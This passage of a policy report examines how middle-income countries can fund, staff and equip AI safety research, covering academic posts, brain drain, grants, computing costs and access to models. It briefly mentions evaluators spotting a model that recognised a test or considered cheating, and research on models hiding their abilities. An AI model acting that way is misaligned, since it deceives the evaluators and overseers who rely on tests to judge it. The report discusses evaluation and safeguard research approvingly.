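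Still, the American figures suggest that India's publication minimums aren't the main obstacle. A researcher who would otherwise have published 12 papers in eight years would have about 11 after a step of 0.1, which is above the eight that the UGC draft requires. A small loss matters more when a committee ranks applicants by number of papers, and most when the committee decides that half of the papers belong to another subject.

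### Ways to create a post

A joint appointment gives one person a place in two departments. The departments can split the salary, so the post costs each of them less, but each may expect more than half of the person's time, and promotion depends on two sets of colleagues. A written agreement can prevent many of these problems by naming a home department, limiting the total teaching load and putting people from both subjects on the promotion committee. The applicant should get this agreement before accepting the job.

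Hiring several people around one theme avoids the problem of eligibility, because no one has to qualify in two subjects. A university might appoint a computer scientist who tests language models and a lawyer who works on product liability, each in the usual department, and have them supervise students together. The University of Wisconsin–Madison began hiring this way in 1998 and went on to cover almost 50 themes. A university in Nairobi could start with two people, though it would need two vacancies at about the same time. If one of the two people left, the university would also have to stop the department from giving the post to someone with no interest in the theme.

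A research chair pays for a senior academic and usually some students. The South African government's research chairs run for five years and can be renewed up to a total of 15, long enough to supervise several doctorates to completion. A chair works well when a country already has a respected researcher who might otherwise leave. It does little for new graduates unless the holder can offer jobs as well as studentships. The group may also break up when the holder retires.

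A research centre with its own posts can advertise for the mixture of skills it needs. It can also put a lawyer and an engineer in neighbouring offices, which should reduce the delays that Leahey describes. But a centre funded by grants can promise jobs only for as long as the grants last, and candidates with other offers take that into account.

Hiring around a theme looks the most practical option for public universities in India and Brazil, because each person can meet the existing rules for one subject. It does not directly help graduates trained in two disciplines, who may have to build a record in one and return to combining them after getting a permanent post. This delay makes poor use of their unusual training. Universities that want such people sooner need joint appointments with proper agreements, or centres with long-term funding.

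### Cape Town and Madras

The University of Cape Town (UCT) launched its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025 with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. The hub's plans for the next three years cover research, training and influence on policy (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Jonathan Shock, who is interim director of UCT's wider AI initiative and belongs to its mathematics department, named election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs as neglected subjects. Studying them requires political scientists, lawyers and economists as well as people who build models.

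The money comes from AI for Development, a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre runs with British support. The hub is one of the programme's 13 multidisciplinary laboratories. It also works with established networks such as Masakhane, a community of researchers who build technology for African languages. These partners give the hub far more expertise than it could afford to employ.

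Most doctorates take longer than three years, so a student who starts in the hub's first year will probably finish after the current plan ends. UCT pays Shock's salary whatever happens to the hub, but the salary of a researcher on a hub contract depends on it. The 20 planned student places will make the need for secure posts more pressing, because the graduates will need jobs. The clearest sign of success in 2030 would be a few AI safety lecturers on UCT's ordinary payroll.

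The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras opened in 2023. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, is a computer scientist with a permanent post at the institute, which the Indian government funds. Google gave the centre $1 million at the start, and the telecoms company Ericsson later joined as a corporate member. The centre has collaborated on legal work with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent research organisation.

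Collaborating with an outside legal centre lets an engineering institute do legal work without having to judge whether a lawyer qualifies for one of its posts. However, the institute loses that expertise if the partnership ends, and its engineering students don't have daily contact with lawyers. The corporate money carries a different risk, since a centre that studies responsible AI may need to criticise a donor's product. Ravindran's permanent post offers some protection, but junior staff on project money have less.

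The Indian Institutes of Technology are largely free of the UGC's hiring rules because a separate Act of Parliament governs them. This makes it easier for IIT Madras to create an unusual post, and it has the reputation to attract applicants. State universities, which teach most Indian students, would find it harder to do the same.

### Where AI researchers train and work

An academic post keeps a researcher in the country only if it can compete with offers from abroad. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate by MacroPolo, an American think tank, that 42% of top-tier AI researchers migrate abroad. The figure is the share of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who worked outside the country of their first degree, which MacroPolo used as a rough guide to where they came from. That share fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022.

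China accounts for much of the change. In 2022, about 47% of these researchers had first degrees from China, and 28% of the whole group worked there, up from 11% in 2019. The United States had 18% of the first degrees and 42% of the jobs. Only about a fifth of the researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India, but in 2019 nearly all of them had worked abroad.

These figures are four years old and probably miss most of the researchers relevant to this subject, because few lawyers or political scientists publish at NeurIPS. A country like Kenya has so few authors there that two people emigrating could greatly change its percentage. For a university with only two possible supervisors, the loss would be far more serious than any world average indicates.

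Pay is an obvious reason to leave. A new assistant professor at an ordinary Indian university starts on basic pay of 57,700 rupees a month under the 2016 scale, or less than $8,000 a year. Allowances add a good deal to this, and the money buys much more in India than it would in the United States, but leading American AI companies often pay researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year. No public university in a middle-income country can match that, and most American universities can't either.

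Universities can also lose researchers to firms in their own country. Okolo and Raji list Bangalore, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Jakarta and Lagos among the cities becoming centres for AI, and firms there hire from the same small group of graduates as universities do.

Universities generally cannot match company salaries, but they can do more about the other reasons researchers leave, such as short contracts, heavy teaching, unreliable computing and long waits for promotion. Some researchers will accept much lower pay for secure work on a question they care about, but few will do so for a one-year contract.

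### Fulbright scholars who had to go home

The effect of moving home on a scientist's research is hard to measure. Comparing scientists who return with those who stay would be misleading, because American employers try hardest to keep the most productive. The economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie avoided this problem by using a visa rule. The Foreign Fulbright Program pays for foreigners to study in the United States and requires them to go home for at least two years afterwards. Other foreign students can usually try to stay.

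Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion?*, followed 249 Fulbright fellows after their doctorates, along with 249 similar foreign-born scientists who had no return requirement. The requirement clearly changed where people lived. In an earlier version of the study with 244 pairs, *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, the fellows spent more than twice as many of their years after graduation outside the United States as the other scientists did.

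The visa rule can then serve as what economists call an instrument, something that changes where scientists live without otherwise affecting their research. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of a year abroad = (fellows' papers − controls' papers) ÷ (fellows' years abroad − controls' years abroad)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years the fellows publish one paper fewer than the controls and spend three more years outside the United States. Each extra year outside then reduces output by a third of a paper. The method compares everyone who faced the rule with everyone who didn't, so the result isn't biased even though the most successful people in each group found ways to stay.

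Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, found a large loss of research output for scientists in countries with low income per person, but none for those in high-income countries. A Fulbright fellow who returned to a rich country could expect to be about as productive there as in the United States.

The calculation fails if the fellows were weaker scientists from the start, because it would then attribute an existing difference to the country. A comment published with Kahn and MacGarvie's *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* raises this problem, noting that the fellows don't appear to have been chosen at random. But if Fulbright fellows were weaker whichever country they came from, those from rich countries should also have published less, and they didn't. The objection therefore works only if the programme picked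 weaker candidates mainly from poor countries, which is possible but a narrower claim.

The result is also hard to apply to middle-income countries, which lie between the two groups. A scientist returning to Shanghai now has far better facilities than one who returned in 2000, when China was much poorer. A scientist returning to Nigeria may be closer to the worst case. The size of the loss probably depends more on equipment, colleagues and free time than on national income itself, and a government can improve those conditions at one institute long before the country becomes rich.

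AI safety research may be a little easier to do in one's home country than laboratory science. A researcher in Accra can download an open-weight model and rent a processor, whereas a biologist without a working freezer can't do experiments that need one. But colleagues who catch mistakes are as hard to replace in AI safety as in any other field.

A country can benefit even when a scientist loses by returning. Kahn and MacGarvie found that when fellows came from countries with weak science, researchers in those countries cited their articles more than those of the controls. MacGarvie also found that fellows wrote more papers with home-country authors, even when the fellows themselves weren't counted as such, and fewer with American authors, but more with both. So the fellows who went home kept some of their American contacts and connected them with home-country colleagues.

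China and Brazil attach similar conditions to some of their own scholarships for study abroad. The Fulbright results suggest that such conditions bring knowledge home but, in the case of poor countries, reduce how much research the scholarship holders do. If a returning AI safety researcher spends two years without a suitable post, the country gets very little in exchange for the lost research. A return requirement makes most sense when the government also guarantees a job, some computing power and time for research.

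### Getting help from researchers abroad

Governments can offer researchers incentives to return instead of requiring them to. China's Young Thousand Talents programme gave early-career scientists money to come back and set up their own groups. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that early recruits published more papers as senior authors than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The best scientists were less likely to accept. Kenya can't afford to equip hundreds of laboratories as China did, but one well-supported group in AI safety would cost much less.

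Researchers abroad could also hold part-time posts. India's VAJRA scheme, launched in 2017, invited overseas scientists to spend up to three months a year at an Indian institution and offered $15,000 for the first month. That is close to two years of a new assistant professor's basic pay, so local staff may well resent it. The cost is easier to defend if the visitor co-supervises students by video all year and teaches the local supervisor a method they can keep using after the visit.

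Shorter visits can also help. The Carnegie African Diaspora Fellowship Program has paid African-born academics in the United States and Canada to spend two weeks to three months at universities in countries including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. An AI safety researcher could use such a visit to examine a thesis, plan a study with a hospital or help a department write its first job advertisement in the field.

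Some researchers abroad help without being part of any scheme. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African meeting on machine learning, began in 2017 and is one of the Cape Town hub's partners. Some of its founders worked at DeepMind in London at the time and could bring in speakers and sponsors whom a new lecturer in Africa would have struggled to reach. If they had stayed at home, they would probably have had more students but fewer of these contacts.

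Researchers abroad can help only when somebody at home can use their work. A researcher in California can review a draft evaluation for the Kenyan health service but can't negotiate with the hospital, notice that nurses have stopped using the tool, or answer the ministry at short notice. A country's first secure local post is therefore worth more than another adviser overseas. Once it has two or three researchers at home, it can benefit a good deal from ten abroad.

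## Money, computing power and access to models

Secure posts depend on continued funding, and few governments in middle-income countries set money aside for AI safety or governance research. Researchers there combine state grants, foreign aid, philanthropy and gifts from AI companies, each with its own rules about who can apply and how long the funding lasts.

### Who pays

China pays for most of its research itself. A general grant from its National Natural Science Foundation is worth about 500,000 yuan ($70,000) over four years, and applicants must work at a registered Chinese institution. In Brazil, São Paulo's state research foundation (FAPESP) and federal partners chose six applied AI centres in 2021. Each can receive 1 million reais a year for up to ten years, and partner companies match that amount. Neither scheme reserves money for safety, so a team testing chatbots competes with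 teams building tools for farms and hospitals.

India has set aside 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) for "Safe and trusted AI" under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. That is 0.2% of the mission's five-year budget of about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). Computing power gets 44%.

Kenya and South Africa depend more on foreign aid. One source is AI for Development, the Canadian and British programme that funds the Cape Town hub. Britain announced an £80 million collaboration around the programme in November 2023 and contributed £38 million itself. The aims included at least eight research laboratories at African universities and influence for at least five African countries in the world debate on AI, though there is no agreed way to measure that influence.

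The most relevant recent philanthropic call for proposals is *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run by Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic Ventures. It offered around $10 million to researchers, writers, builders and conveners working on how middle powers can make AI safer, with a deadline of 23 October 2026. Its examples of middle powers are all high-income: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. The funders say the list isn't fixed and that they welcome good proposals about other plausible middle powers.

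India and Brazil could make a strong case to the funders, who are looking for market power, diplomatic weight and talent, and want a wider range of democratic countries to shape AI. South Africa could probably make one too. Kenya would have to rely on its diplomacy and its part in the joint testing exercises. China falls outside the call's purpose because the funders regard it and the United States as the two powers that dominate AI.

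In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, without restricting applicants by country. A team in Nairobi could apply, but it would be competing with groups in California whose work the funder already knew.

AI companies give cash and credits. In 2025 Google announced $1 million each for AI institutes at the University of Pretoria and the University of the Witwatersrand. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in credits for querying its models, which can cover a pilot study but not a salary.

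| Funder | Amount | Length or deadline | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China, general grants | About $70,000 per project | Four years | Researchers at registered Chinese institutions |
| FAPESP and partners | 1 million reais a year per centre, plus company money | Up to ten years | Brazilian research institutions with company partners |
| AI for Development | £80 million announced in 2023 | Three years for the Cape Town hub's plan | Mainly African institutions |
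| Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million; most grants $100,000 to $2 million | Closed 23 October 2026 | People working on the role of middle powers |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | One year | Researchers in countries OpenAI serves |

### The fund that states have not created

In September 2024, United Nations member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. The main proposal in his July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, is a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a first group of countries over two to four years.

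The proposal sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connections, little expertise and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries develop their own large models. The fund would start with tier 0 countries and, where appropriate, those in tier 1, which are running their first pilot projects. It would pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models.

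Guterres expects most of these countries to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya are in none of those groups. If the fund opened, the middle-income countries with the most AI research would probably be among the last to receive money from it. They could still use the coordination service for funders that Guterres proposed alongside the fund.

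Guterres also suggested some unusual sources of money, such as voluntary contributions from large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year that way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in annual transactions. The precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace a $3 billion fund would take over 20 years to fill.

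States have since discussed the fund but have not created it. The United Nations page that tracks the original request, *Objective 5.9*, marks the milestone as completed because Guterres submitted the report. In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres then promised consultations with governments and possible funders.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a text on digital policy, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. Its section on AI sets up no fund. States agreed to use existing mechanisms and asked UN agencies to map their training schemes and fill the gaps, including through a fellowship for government officials and research programmes. The Group of 77 had wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the European Union and others preferred to keep the approach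 agreed in 2024, and the outcome largely reflected their position. A separate task force will report in 2027 on gaps in finance for digital development generally, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

Guterres renewed his appeal at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, calling for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In his speech, which the United Nations published, he said the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is nearly as large as the UN's own budget for 2026. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for the year and abolished nearly 2,900 posts, according to United Nations University (2026).

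In July 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the fund, which was still only "proposed" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* mentions calls for more investment but no pledges. Later that month Guterres said that recommendations for the fund would come soon and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

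Even the cost of taking part in talks remains a problem. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained from a November 2026 vote on an AI governance text because poorer countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue. A research centre in a middle-income country would be unwise to count on the UN fund in its budget.

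### How the source of money shapes the research

Funders decide which questions researchers can get money to study. Most AI funding in Africa goes to applications in health, farming and education, according to an essay on open models that Brookings published in early 2025. Its advice to safety researchers is to seek some of that money by showing how safety problems threaten the applications. For example, a team could tell the funder of a teaching tool that false answers will hurt pupils and the funder's reputation.

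This is good advice for a team with no other income, and it leads to useful work. But it also ties the safety team to a funder who wants the project to succeed. If the team finds the teaching tool unfit for use, it has to tell the people who pay it. Funders with farming budgets are also unlikely to pay for research on whether a model hides its abilities.

A funder concerned about extreme risks pushes research in the opposite direction. The Astralis call is about AI that could automate AI research, and it predicts such AI within a decade. A researcher in Johannesburg who studies how municipalities use AI to cut off electricity would have to describe the project very differently to fit the call. If the centre has two funders with different interests, it can turn down a grant that would distort its work.

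Short grants also affect who can take a job. If a post depends on a three-year grant with a 50% chance of each renewal, it has a 25% chance of lasting nine years. If the chance of each renewal is 80%, that rises to 64%. A supervisor on such a contract can't honestly promise to stay until a doctoral student finishes. The ten-year Brazilian grants are much more secure, although a million reais (less than $200,000) a year won't pay for many people.

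Applying for grants also takes research time. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian health researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal to one national scheme. About one in five proposals succeeded, so applicants together spent around 170 working days for each grant awarded. At a small centre that depends on several short grants, paperwork could easily take up the equivalent of a full-time researcher's time.

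### Lower success for mixed proposals

Research that combines disciplines faces a further problem. In a 2016 *Nature* paper, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua studied all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. The paper has an unusual strength, because the scheme covers every discipline from physics to the arts and the data include failed proposals.

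Applicants to the scheme state which fields their project belongs to and what percentage falls in each. The fields form a tree, with narrow specialities grouped into broader subjects. Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure that biologists use for the diversity of species. A proposal scores higher when its fields are farther apart on the tree and when its percentages are more even. A project that is half computer science and half law therefore scores higher than one split between two branches of computer science or one that is 95% computer science and 5% law.

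Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded. This remained true after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution, so the pattern wasn't simply due to mixed proposals coming from weaker universities or from fields with low success rates.

The result doesn't prove that reviewers are biased. Mixed proposals might be worse on average, perhaps because they have to explain two methods in the space meant for one. The study didn't measure quality independently, so it can't rule this out. It also comes from a rich country with a large research council. Still, the most likely explanation is that specialist reviewers each find the part in their own field too thin, so the proposal gets two middling scores when it needs high ones to be funded.

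The team behind the Swahili chatbot study could get around this by sending the tests to a computing panel and the work on liability to a law panel. But it might then win only half the money, and the lawyers need the test results. It would be better for the funder to change how it assesses such proposals. Bromham and colleagues suggest using their measure to find proposals that need a different kind of assessment. China's National Natural Science Foundation went further in 2020 and created a department for interdisciplinary science. A small research council in Kenya could get much of the benefit by having the two reviewers discuss the proposal before scoring it.

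### What safety research needs in computing

Much of the work is cheap. Companies charge for queries by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The multilingual study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran 315 prompts in each of ten languages ten times, for a total of 31,500 queries per model configuration. If each answer has 500 tokens and the company charges $10 per million tokens, testing one configuration costs about $160. Testing costs several times more with models that reason at length before answering, or in languages such as Telugu, which models often split into many small tokens. Testing agents costs even more because a single task may take hundreds of steps.

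To look inside a model, researchers have to run it themselves, and the main constraint is memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or two processors with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter cuts this to 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one processor, but compression can change how the model behaves. One of the largest open-weight models, with a trillion parameters, needs about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so it requires a server with eight processors.

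The cost of training from scratch depends on the number of calculations, roughly 6 × *N* × *D* for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text. The table assumes that each processor rents for $2 an hour and that an older Nvidia A100 runs at about 40% of its theoretical speed.

| Task | Processors or queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test one closed model in ten languages | 31,500 queries | $160 |
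| Run a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 hours | Two processors | $8,000 |
| Run a trillion-parameter model for 2,000 hours | Eight processors | $32,000 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 270 processor-hours | $500 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 190,000 processor-hours | $370,000 |
| Train a frontier model | Tens of thousands of processors for months | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

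A university in a lower-middle-income country could afford the first four rows. The small trained model is useful because researchers can control exactly what is in its training data, for example by leaving out all examples of refusals in Swahili. But some behaviour appears only in very capable models, so researchers cannot study it in a small one.

Many African researchers can't reach even this level. According to a Brookings essay, a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions, found that 1% owned GPUs and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with awkward limits. Most of those who paid could afford $1,000 a month, which the essay equates with two hours a day on an old A100. That works out at about $17 an hour, which is several times what many providers charge for one A100 and closer to the price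 of a server with several. A researcher who shops around should therefore get more time than the essay suggests.

The essay's figures for buying a processor look too low. It puts the price of an A100 at 22% of annual output per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. For Kenya that would be around $1,500, but a new A100 has typically cost $10,000 or more. Buying one is therefore even less affordable than the essay suggests, and renting makes more sense for most groups. Renting also reduces the disruption from power cuts, which average 87 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, because a job running in another country continues when the office loses power.

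### Where the processors are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins of Oxford University mapped where the largest cloud companies offer AI processors to the public and divided countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts the kind of processors companies use to develop models. The "Compute South" hosts processors better suited to running existing models. "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud AI processors.

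The Oxford team later counted AI data centres in only 32 countries, as *The New York Times* reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. India had several, but Africa and South America had very few. These counts leave out private and university machines, and companies have announced many new sites since.

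Whether the processor is in Nairobi or Frankfurt hardly matters for an evaluation that uses made-up prompts, but it matters a good deal for a study of real patients, because Kenya's data protection law sets conditions on sending personal data abroad. A team with hospital records may need to use a local machine or spend months negotiating.

Researchers who rent computing power abroad also depend on other governments' rules. The Brookings essay raised concerns about an American regulation of January 2025 that would have restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The American government dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, but the episode still shows how quickly access can change for reasons unrelated to the researcher. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, argues that China, India and the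 Gulf states are giving countries in the Global South more choice of technology. More suppliers should help lower prices. They also make a ban by any one government less damaging, provided the research software runs on more than one supplier's chips.

Public computing is the other way to reduce this dependence. By the end of 2025 the IndiaAI Mission had made more than 38,000 processors available to Indian companies, universities, students and public bodies, at a subsidised price averaging about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per processor per hour. At that price, a university group could run the eight-processor server for 2,000 hours for about $12,000 instead of $32,000.

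The scheme's largest users, however, are companies building Indian models. Sarvam, a start-up in Bangalore, got 4,096 advanced processors for six months. A safety team that needs only eight can still lose out if the scheme rewards big commercial plans. Reserving 1% of the scheme's processor hours for independent testing would be enough for dozens of such teams. South Africa and Brazil also have national supercomputing centres that academics can use, though not on this scale.

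### Access that companies ration

Researchers can't buy every kind of access to a closed model. Anyone with a credit card can query one if its developer serves their country, but paying customers usually see only the finished answer, from a version with all its safeguards in place. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so researchers there mostly study Chinese models, many of them open-weight.

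Companies give selected evaluators more:

- They let them test a model before its release, when the results can still change what the company does.
- They provide a version without the training to refuse, which shows what the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards.
- They show the model's full written reasoning, which can reveal that it recognised a test or considered cheating.
- They answer questions about how they trained the model, such as whether it had seen the test before.

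The British and American government institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release since 2024. In 2025, OpenAI let METR, an American non-profit, see GPT-5's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. The twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined documented no comparable access. The Brookings essay cites Sienka Dounia, who works on alignment with the ILINA Program in Kenya, as saying that companies respond sceptically to requests for access.

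Companies have fair reasons for restricting some access. A model without safeguards can help criminals, and a leak before release can seriously harm a company. No company could give that access to every university that asks. But companies tend to choose evaluators they already know, and evaluators become known through earlier access. A capable team in Chennai or São Paulo can therefore be shut out for years even if no one has judged its work to be poor.

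Ordinary users also take a legal risk when they test safeguards. Many companies forbid attempts to bypass them, and a researcher who tries to for a study can lose their account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith. This would require little of companies, and it would probably help researchers in Kenya more than those in California, who can more easily reach someone at the company.

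A Brookings essay recommends that researchers build expertise that companies lack, especially in African languages, and trade it for access. That could work while automated judges remain weak in those languages, but a company can end the exchange when it no longer wants the expertise. The essay also suggests writing access into government contracts or international agreements, which would make it harder to withdraw.

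### A ten-person centre in Nairobi

This example adds up these costs for a centre in Nairobi that would test AI systems in Kenyan languages and study how to regulate them. It assumes salaries above those at a typical public university and below those that foreign software companies pay their best engineers in the city.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Director | $60,000 |
| Three senior researchers (computer science, law, public health) | $120,000 |
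| Four junior researchers | $88,000 |
| Research engineer | $45,000 |
| Finance and grants manager | $25,000 |
| Pension, insurance and other employment costs, at 15% | $51,000 |
| Doctors, nurses and native speakers who mark answers, and fieldwork | $60,000 |
| Rented processors | $32,000 |
| Model queries and AI coding tools | $18,000 |
| Office, internet and back-up power | $45,000 |
| Conferences, travel and visas | $30,000 |
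| Equipment, ethical review and audit | $26,000 |
| University overhead, at 13% of the above | $78,000 |
| Total | $678,000 |

People account for well over half the total, and computing for about 7%. If the centre halved these salaries, the total would fall to about $460,000, but the centre would probably lose its engineer within a year. A proper hospital trial could double the cost of fieldwork.

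Three years of this would cost just over $2 million, about the top of the usual range for an Astralis grant. India, which has more than twenty times Kenya's population, allocated close to the same amount for five years of work on safe and trusted AI under its national mission.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, nearly the annual cost of the entire centre in Nairobi. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its models, but even a quarter of the $600,000 would pay for the centre's director and two of its senior researchers.

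The centre's nine researchers would each have about $8 a day to spend on AI. Giving them as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost $5.4 million a year, or eight times the centre's whole budget.

### Whether AI tools narrow the gap

With $8 a day to spend on AI, a lawyer in Nairobi can write the code for a simple evaluation. An engineer can ask an agent to repeat an experiment from a published paper and find out by the afternoon whether the method works in Swahili. The first few dollars probably matter most, because they buy help with tasks that nobody at the centre could otherwise do.

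The effect of this gap depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending tails off. If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount to a researcher's output, going from $8 to $80 helps as much as going from $80 to $800. OpenAI's researchers are about two and a half of these tenfold steps ahead, which would give them a large lead, though far less than 300 times the output. But if they can run hundreds of agents in parallel on separate problems, their output could rise almost in line with spending. The centre would then fall further behind each year even as its own work improved.

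Wages make this worse for poorer countries. A junior researcher at the Nairobi centre costs $88 a working day, and a leading American laboratory pays many times more, so research that needs a lot of patient human work has been cheaper to do in Nairobi. AI costs the same in dollars in Kenya and the United States. When agents take over that work, Kenya loses much of its price advantage, as it may with the office jobs that rich countries send abroad.

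AI does little to speed up fieldwork in hospitals, so a centre that spends its money on fieldwork and uses cheap AI for code and statistics can produce studies that OpenAI's researchers couldn't easily do from San Francisco. AI tools probably narrow the gap between an ordinary university in Kenya and one in Europe, while the gap between both and the leading companies widens. Open-weight models and falling prices help the universities, but also everyone else.

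When the companies spend more, outsiders also have more to check. If a laboratory's agents produce ten times as many safety studies, nine researchers in Nairobi can't read them all. They would do better to pick the few claims that matter for Kenya and try to reproduce those.

### Better uses for the money

A poor state has obvious other uses for the centre's $678,000 a year. Kenya pays its community health promoters 5,000 shillings a month, or about $465 a year, so the same money would pay around 1,450 of them. GiveWell, an American organisation that compares charities, estimates that some of the best save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, the centre's budget would save about 135 lives a year. Nobody can show that a centre for AI safety and governance would do as much good.

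Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. Grigorian sees a better opportunity in adopting AI, by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively.

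That is a powerful argument against building a national frontier model or a data centre full of expensive processors that will be out of date in a few years, but it is much weaker against a small testing centre. A government that adopts AI in its clinics and tax offices has to find out which systems work in order to govern them well, and the seller is a poor source for that information.

Whether a grant takes money from other needs depends on the funder. Astralis would not have spent its $10 million on health workers in Kenya, so a Kenyan centre that won a grant would take nothing from them. A bilateral aid agency might well have spent the money that way, because AI for Development draws on the same British and Canadian aid that pays for health and schools. Even a grant that takes nothing from aid budgets does some harm if a centre uses it to hire a statistician whom the health ministry badly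 needs.

A government can keep the cost of independent testing and research in proportion by setting it as a share of what it spends on AI. If that share were 2%, the Nairobi centre would be justified once Kenyan public bodies bought about $34 million of AI a year. It would pay for itself if its advice saved them more than 2% of that spending through cancelled or improved contracts. A country that buys much less AI would do better to share a centre with its neighbours and pay for one or two people of its own who can interpret the results.

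## Institutes and networks that connect researchers to government

Good research is of little use to a ministry that never asked for it or can't interpret it. An intermediary, such as an AI safety institute, takes questions from officials, runs or pays for tests, and turns the results into advice.

### From an official's question to a usable answer

If a health ministry asks whether a chatbot for pregnant women is safe, the question is too vague to test. The institute or network has to find out what the ministry needs to decide, such as whether to renew a contract in June, and which failures would change that decision. It might then narrow the question to how often the chatbot fails to tell women with signs of an emergency to go to a clinic.

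Writing tests for AI systems takes local knowledge. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as having "thrown away water". A chatbot that relies on the literal translation could miss the emergency, and an evaluator who speaks only English wouldn't think to check for this.

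Suppose nurses write 400 emergency messages and the chatbot misses 32, or 8%. Another 400 messages would give a slightly different result, so the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 11%. The official needs that range and a recommendation, such as refusing to renew the contract until the supplier adds automatic referrals. The institute or network connecting researchers to government must also repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

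### Where the link breaks

Organizations that connect researchers to government can do little without a right to examine the systems that government uses. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's welfare records, but it was refused access and could publish only its method and its findings on human rights. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this case and another in Buenos Aires, where a court ordered examinations of the city's facial recognition system after two civil-society groups challenged it. The system could legally search only for listed fugitives, but the examinations found searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

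Without technical staff, the body has to accept the supplier's figures and can't judge the work of a university it hires. The number of systems can also overwhelm a small team. India's government has identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Testing a tenth of them in a year would mean more than one evaluation a week.

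Lack of demand may be the hardest problem to fix. Eticas, the auditing organisation where Galdon Clavell and Magaard work, assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The developers willingly shared code and data, but those who fixed the problems got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better funding. Officials also have little incentive to seek testing if they can buy an untested system without consequences. Requiring ministries to get an independent test before signing any large AI contract would give them a reason to call the institute.

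### A central public institute

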